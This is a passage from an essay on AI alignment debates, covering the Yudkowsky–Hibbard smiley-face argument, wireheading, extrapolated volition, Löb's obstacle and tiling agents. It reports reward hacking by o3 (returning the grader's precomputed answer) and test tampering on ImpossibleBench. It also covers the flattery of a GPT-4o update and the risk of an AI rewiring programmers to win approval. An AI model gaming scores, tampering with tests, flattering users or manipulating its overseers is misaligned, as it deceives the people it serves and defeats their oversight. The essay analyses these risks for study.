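Yudkowsky explained that telling two pictures apart is easy because the difference is in the pictures, but nothing in a picture determines whether it should be classed as good or bad. In his example, a machine learns from three pictures of human smiles marked as good and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car marked as bad. The rule "smiling humans are good" fits all fifteen examples, but so does "anything shaped like a smile is good". Later the machine is shown two more human smiles and three smiley faces. A superintelligence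 can easily tell the human smiles from the smiley faces, but if it learned the broader rule, it will value all five.

The machine can tell a smiley face from a human one but has no reason to care about the difference. This answers Hibbard's charge, in *Reply to AIRisk*, that Yudkowsky's assumptions contradict each other. Hibbard thought they required a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell the two faces apart.

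Hibbard's best reply was that he would reward the machine for classifying things as people do, and people agree almost unanimously that a smiley face isn't human. Yudkowsky had anticipated this too, objecting that tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as human agreement. Hibbard's relearning is also circular, because the humans the machine already recognises help decide who else is human. If it ever counts a talking doll as a person, the doll's approval will reinforce the mistake. Still, I think Yudkowsky was wrong to see "no relevant difference" between this scheme and the hard-wired one. People could correct many early mistakes in a machine that keeps learning from them, and would lose that chance only if it became powerful enough to manufacture their approval.

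Yudkowsky kept the smiley-face example when the chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, quotes Yudkowsky's warning that such an AI would seem to work fine during development and turn catastrophic once it was smarter than its programmers. Loosemore sides with Hibbard and suggests making the machine check its plans with the programmers. Yudkowsky had responded to a similar idea by saying that the machine might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why it would not check with them before the rewiring.

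Loosemore's check works if the machine treats the programmers' present answer as binding. If the machine is designed to get as much approval as possible, it gains by rewiring the programmers. The builders therefore still have to give it the right motive. Muehlhauser made the same point to Hibbard in 2012, writing that "capability does not imply motivation" in answer to Hibbard's claim that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values.

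### What Hibbard conceded in 2012

Hibbard gave up his original scheme that September. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admitted that a machine rewarded for people's long-term satisfaction would modify the people to make them easier to satisfy. He said this flaw affected the versions he had published in 2001, 2004 and 2008. He credited the general point to two AI theorists, Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, though Yudkowsky had made much the same point in 2003 with his example of a happiness drug.

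Hibbard conceded nothing about smiley faces and did not withdraw any of his criticisms of CV. He wrote that he had already explained the error in the smiley-face argument, and that the argument was now moot because he had abandoned the design.

By then he had a replacement, which he developed in two papers. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard took up a problem posed by the AI researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. They imagined giving an agent a "delusion box" that lets it alter what it observes. An agent that wants high observed rewards will use the box to show itself the maximum reward of 1 forever. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the box works, and expects an average reward of 0.8 without using it. Its expected reward is at least 0.9 if it uses the box and at most 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82 if it doesn't, even assuming it gets a perfect reward whenever the box does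 not work.

Hibbard's solution was to have the agent value the world as it believes the world to be. It first learns a model q from its history h of actions and observations. It then considers each history z of hidden states that the model allows, and weights that history's value by its probability:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z), summed over all z.

Hibbard gave the example of his dogs, which were out of sight but, he believed, resting happily in the kitchen. He cared about the dogs themselves, and a false belief that they were happy would only make it harder for him to look after them. In his two worked examples, agents built this way do not deceive themselves. He acknowledged that this was not a general proof, and that designers would have to describe what they valued well enough for the agent to find it in a model it had not yet learned. The smiley-face problem could return here, because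 a description of a happy human might match something else.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes a counterexample to the idea that an agent won't delude itself if it values the state of the world. If the agent's value function treats the deluded reward as part of that state, the agent still gets its highest score by deluding itself. The designer therefore also has to pick the right features of the world for the agent to value. Hibbard told the paper's authors that his own functions were different in spirit from the one in the counterexample.

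In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard addressed the error in his old scheme. An AI must be powerful to learn human values, but a powerful AI is safe only if it already knows them. He therefore split the work between two agents. The first, a learning agent, observes people and produces a model of the world, including each person's values, but takes no other action. Separate AIs of roughly human ability talk to people on its behalf. The second agent starts acting in the world only after the model is ready.

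When the acting agent considers a possible future, it has a simulated version of each living person explore that future and rate it between 0 and 1. The simulated people rate it by the values those people hold now, so the agent gains nothing by changing their values later. It also gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please, because only people on a list drawn up by the designers rate the future. The list also excludes smiley faces and dolls, provided the model of each listed person is accurate.

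Hibbard replaced the strict least-happy rule with one that passes each rating u through a curve f(u), which always rises but flattens towards the top, and averages the results. This favours people with low ratings, but how strongly depends on the curve. With f(u) = 1 − e^(−u), the earlier scores of 9, 9 and 2, rescaled to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, average about 0.46 and beat 6, 6 and 5, which average 0.43. With f(u) = 1 − e^(−5u), the policy scoring 6, 6 and 5 wins by 0.94 to 0.87. Both curves meet Hibbard's conditions, so the designers still have to decide how much the worst off matter. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, called this part of the design "a hack" and said he knew of no good theoretical answer.

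Hibbard's 2012 design is much closer to CV than the one he defended in 2005. Instead of simply trying to make people happy, the machine acts on what they would prefer after seeing where its actions lead. This means considering what people would want if they knew more, but not if they thought faster or were the people they wish they were. Hibbard had told Yudkowsky that extrapolation belonged to intelligence, but the 2012 design uses a modest form of it to define the machine's goals.

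This paper won Hibbard his prize from the Singularity Institute. According to the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), it had offered $1,000 for the best paper on safe designs or goals for general AI, and it made the award at a conference in Oxford. MIRI's *Four Articles Added to Research Page* (2013) says that Hibbard's conference papers built on the institute's own work and were partly inspired by his dialogue with Muehlhauser.

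### Models that know the goal and cheat anyway

Researchers can now test part of the smiley-face argument on real systems. In reward hacking, an AI gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had done this in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at a set of AI research tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to write faster code, but it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned that instead. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

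In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini edited the tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model could pass only by ignoring the instructions or tampering with the tests. On one set of these tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time.

These results support Yudkowsky on the central point. A system can understand what people want and still do something else that scores well, so cheating need not be a failure of intelligence. But the results also fit Hibbard's view that capable machines would learn what people mean. The o3 model did not misunderstand its task, as a machine with a bad definition of "smile" would. The results also do not show that a machine would replace humanity with smiley faces, since these models exploited tests in software tasks.

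Neither experiment tests Hibbard's own proposal, which rewards human satisfaction instead of test scores. OpenAI unintentionally came closer in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, using an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later said the extra reward had probably weakened an existing check on flattery. Hibbard would have objected that a thumbs-up measures momentary pleasure, whereas he always wanted to reward long-term satisfaction. But developers can't wait twenty years to find out whether an answer improved someone's life. They would have to train the model on a prediction of that person's satisfaction, and the model could learn to exploit errors in the prediction.

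## Whether volitions converge, history ends and goals can be proved stable

CV can guide a machine only if there is something that humanity wants, and Hibbard doubted that the machine would find it. He argued that a prediction is a probability distribution over possible futures, and that there may be no single volition that holds across all of them. He added that the laws of physics are not settled, so he could hardly imagine a prediction in which humanity's volition converged, however powerful the machine.

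This argument concerns spread, the unpredictability of what people would want, and Yudkowsky had expected plenty of it. CV's machine extrapolates a range of possibilities, and he thought quantum uncertainty might leave no definite answer even in principle. Where the range is wide, the machine leaves options open and waits for people to decide. It also doesn't look for the best possible future. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want only "emergency first aid", a limited set of measures acceptable across most of the range. Unsettled physics matters little for such measures, since predicting that people would want to stop a plague doesn't require a finished theory of gravity.

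Yudkowsky gave an example of how a crowd can be easier to predict than a person. The machine might calculate with 99% confidence that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing with some proposition. Suppose each person independently has an 80% chance of agreeing. The expected share is then 80%, and its standard deviation for n people is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). With 2,700 people, the standard deviation is about 0.77 percentage points, so the share would fall within Yudkowsky's range about 99% of the time. With six billion people, it is about 0.0005 points.

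The calculation fails if everyone's answer depends on the same unknown. Suppose people's views depend on a moral argument that nobody has thought of yet, and there is an 80% chance that everyone will accept it. Each person has an 80% chance of agreeing, but the share who agree will be close to either 100% or zero, and adding more people won't bring it closer to 80%. Even if the correlation between any two people's answers is just 0.01, the standard deviation of the share never drops below 4 percentage points, and the chance of it landing between 78% and 82% is only about 38%. CV makes such correlations likely because it has people grow up together and influence one another.

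The machine should then leave that question open, though it could still act on other questions. People would want an asteroid deflected whether or not the moral argument had persuaded them. But Yudkowsky admitted that enough spread would make the proposal fail, because humanity could not be said to want anything, even in an emergency.

He also described what the machine might do if people's wishes did not agree. It could extrapolate further, then try a different order of evaluation, and if that failed too, it should stop. He wanted any such failure to be visible and safe, and called forcing a confident answer "a huge no-no". Hibbard was therefore right that CV might fail to converge, but wrong to treat this as an oversight in the theory. This does not affect Hibbard's other point, that a stalled CV would not hold back rivals.

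### Would wiser people agree?

People's extrapolated wishes might conflict even if a machine could predict them perfectly. Yudkowsky expected more agreement among extrapolated people than among real ones, because many disputes rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, as with Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. This is a reason to expect goodwill to outweigh hatred in the total, but people who wish each other well can still disagree about how to live.

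Philosophers were debating convergence before CV. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances, citing as evidence that moral argument tends to produce agreement. Sharon Street disagreed in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, using the example of an ideally coherent Caligula who wants above all to torture people and has made no mistake of fact or logic. More knowledge and faster thinking would not change his mind. If such a person is possible, idealising people does not guarantee agreement, although CV only has to deal with people who actually exist, and few of them are like Caligula.

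Joe Carlsmith raised a different difficulty in a 2021 essay, *On the Limits of Idealized Values*. A person can be idealised in many ways, which may give different answers, and it is doubtful that any fact about the person determines which is right. Under CV, the machine would ask people which idealisation they would want, but it needs some method of idealising them before it can ask. Yudkowsky conceded that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different stable results, and was content with any of them that made a nice place to live.

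In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argued that most people are unlikely to reach the right moral view and be motivated to act on it, even in favourable conditions. They had more hope for bargains in which groups with different values each get much of what they want, though they warned that threats could spoil the result. Their argument supports Hibbard's doubts about convergence, but for reasons he did not give. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's emergency measures, which people with very different ideals could accept.

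### What "final" meant

In objection 3, Hibbard complained that CV describes a "final" state of the human future, whereas all of history suggests that further progress is always possible. He pointed to one section where Yudkowsky wrote of "self-consistent final dynamics", meaning procedures that would select themselves if used to pick a replacement, and another where Yudkowsky wondered whether a Last Judge should "peek at the extrapolated final outcome" before launch.

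Neither phrase implies that history stops. A country can keep the same procedure for amending its constitution for centuries while its laws and customs change. Yudkowsky also wrote that CV's purpose as an initial dynamic was "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". The best arrangement he could imagine was for people to live under CV "not forever, but to give humanity a breathing space to grow up". He expected direct voting to replace CV once people were wise enough.

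Hibbard had more reason to worry about irreversible choices. Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers would at some point set the AI irrevocably in motion. He guessed that the AI's successor would include a bill of rights, which might bind every later system "forever, even if we change our minds later". Hibbard instead wanted people and machines to keep influencing each other. CV does allow one generation to bind all later ones, although Hibbard's objection misreads the word "final".

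### Proving that a goal never changes

Hibbard's last objection was to SIAI's plan to prove that the AI's goal would survive every change to its code. In the CV document, Yudkowsky had called this problem "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". Eight months later, in the SL4 message *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky divided Friendly AI into four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants that a self-improving machine could provably keep.
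2. Given one of these invariants, design a machine that proves it will follow it.
3. Find a way to translate a human intention, such as "implement the collective volition of humankind", into an invariant, and to check the translation.
4. Intend something good.

Hibbard also cites a second message, GF, which remains unidentified.

Yudkowsky expected some doubt to remain even after a proof. The proof would assume that the chips worked as designed, with a separate calculation for hardware faults, and he suggested perhaps 90% confidence in the translation in problem 3. He also warned that a builder might prove the wrong thing. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that maximises reward. A self-improving version might provably keep the goal "maximize reward channel", then redefine the channel as a counter inside itself and run the counter up, leaving the theorem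 true but useless.

Hibbard objected that any such proof must be carried out in a formal system, and that Kurt Gödel had shown such systems to be incomplete. Gödel's first theorem applies to any consistent system that includes whole-number arithmetic and whose axioms a computer program can list. Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is one example. Every such system has statements it can neither prove nor disprove, so it leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved. By the second theorem, no such system can prove its own consistency.

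The first theorem doesn't determine whether a given statement is provable. Consider a counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 forever. Peano arithmetic can prove that the counter will always be even, because 0 is even and adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. This proof covers infinitely many steps, even though Peano arithmetic leaves other truths unproved. Similarly, the builders of an AI would need to prove one property of one machine, which they could design to make the proof possible.

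Rice's theorem is a related limit. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites it as ruling out any general algorithm that decides whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. But a machine can reject every change that it can't prove safe, though it will miss some good ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed such a design in 2003, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

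Hibbard also relied on the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that no machine can match human mathematicians. Penrose's argument starts by assuming that a formal system F can prove everything that humans can. A human who sees that F is consistent can also see that the statement Gödel constructed for F is true, but F can't prove it, which contradicts the assumption. Hibbard concluded that an AI built on a consistent formal system would be less capable than people.

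The usual reply is that the human has to know that F is consistent. F can itself prove that if it is consistent, its Gödel statement is true, so the human has an advantage only if they can establish that F is consistent. Nobody knows how to do that for a system as complicated as a human mind. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, concluded that the early arguments by Penrose and the philosopher John Lucas fail. Gödel himself had made the weaker claim that either no machine can match the idealised human mind in mathematics, or there are mathematical truths that even that mind can't prove. Koellner showed that this claim follows from natural assumptions about truth and proof, but that the same assumptions can't establish that the mind outstrips every machine.

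Hibbard's conclusion would not follow even if Penrose were right, because a limit on what an AI can prove does not limit everything it can do. The AI could use a formal system to check changes to its goal and use guesswork, statistics or any other method to think about the rest of the world.

### The obstacle that MIRI did meet

Yudkowsky had allowed for Gödel's second theorem by suggesting, in problem 2, that the machine might prove only that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, its goal is stable. But a harder problem arises when a machine builds a successor, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Löb showed that if a system can prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true", it can already prove φ.

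The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose a system T proves that if T can prove φ, then φ is true. Adding the assumption that φ is false gives a larger system that can prove that T does not prove φ, which is equivalent to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. The assumption that φ is false must therefore contradict T, which means T proves φ.

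Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove in T that the action serves its goal. Before building a faster machine that follows the same rule, it must prove that any action the new machine proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe itself. It would therefore have to check the new machine's decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building something smarter.

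A machine that assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent can trust a successor that uses Peano arithmetic alone. If something did go wrong at some step, Peano arithmetic could prove that it did by working through the steps. A proof in Peano arithmetic that nothing will ever go wrong must therefore be correct, or Peano arithmetic would contradict itself. But the successor lacks the consistency assumption, so it can't trust a copy of itself. A machine that starts with ten layers of such assumptions can approve a chain of ten successors, each with a weaker logic than the one before.

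Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 paper in MIRI's series on open problems in Friendly AI. A tiling agent approves successors very similar to itself, including in their goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless chain of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. They considered this only a partial solution and left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

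The mathematician Nik Weaver responded in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He suggested letting the second agent think but not act, so that the first only has to judge its conclusions. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Such limits make the problem easier by reducing the independence that causes the difficulty.

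In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) proposed his own solution, arguing that the whole difficulty comes from reasoning about infinite sets, which a finite universe doesn't require. In arithmetic with only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, where counting past 2 returns to 0, checking three cases proves that x + x + x = 0 for every x. In principle, an agent could settle any question about a finite world in the same way, using a logic that is consistent and complete. Hibbard put the number of possible states of the universe over the next trillion years at no more than 2^(10¹²⁴).

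Hibbard acknowledged that no machine could check that many cases. A machine would instead need general arguments that cover many cases at once, including arguments about what a successor might prove. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, showed in 2016 that a version of Löb's theorem applies even to machines that search only for proofs up to a limited length, so finite resources don't remove the obstacle. Hibbard's solution also undercuts his 2005 objection, because if a finite universe lets an AI avoid the problems Gödel raised, SIAI could have given him the same answer.

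### From proof to probability

MIRI's researchers also tried replacing proof with probability. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed that a system can have nearly accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. If it gives a statement a probability of 0.7, it can be certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, but not that it is exactly 0.7. That small imprecision avoids the contradictions that exact self-knowledge would cause, but no practical computer could run the system.

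In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method, computable in principle, that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It revises those probabilities so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit them indefinitely. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) still listed tiling as an open problem, along with a harder version in which the successor is more intelligent than its builder.

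The most direct progress came twelve years after the original paper, when Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) proved in *Understanding Trust* that, under certain conditions, an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers to modify itself. They started from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, so they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in.

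In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a single plan that covers every situation. The proof is easy for this version, because any plan that includes self-modification has an equivalent plan without it. But such an agent works out all its future decisions in advance, so it never has to trust a successor whose decisions it can't predict.

Another version chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can go wrong. Suppose an agent must choose a red or a green button twice, and loses its memory in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that its other self chooses red, then red is worth $3.50 and green only $3, so it picks red and misses the $10, which gives it a reason to rewrite itself.

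Demski and colleagues therefore had to assume that such problems don't arise. They also assumed that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation, and that the agent can judge how good its best future action will be before knowing what that action is. They compared this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They described the results as sketches, and wrote that tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they yield much practical advice.

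An undated follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the chess assumption. If the agent's estimate of its future choices is slightly wrong, its argument for not modifying itself weakens by the same amount. The agent would have to reduce this error to zero as it learns, and nobody has shown that it will.

Other researchers have changed the logic instead. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and offers two replacements that avoid Löb's obstacle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026) still argues that the obstacle rules out fully certifying a successor, and proposes only approximate trust over a limited period. The problem Yudkowsky called "relatively straightforward" therefore remains unsolved after more than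 twenty years, though because of Löb's theorem rather than the reasons Hibbard gave.

Even a proof that a system's goals are stable would not be enough. In one result from *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), a system never modifies its goals, but its performance on its real objective still declines because the measure it optimises is only a proxy. Yudkowsky warned of the same kind of gap between proxy and objective in 2005 with his reward counter.
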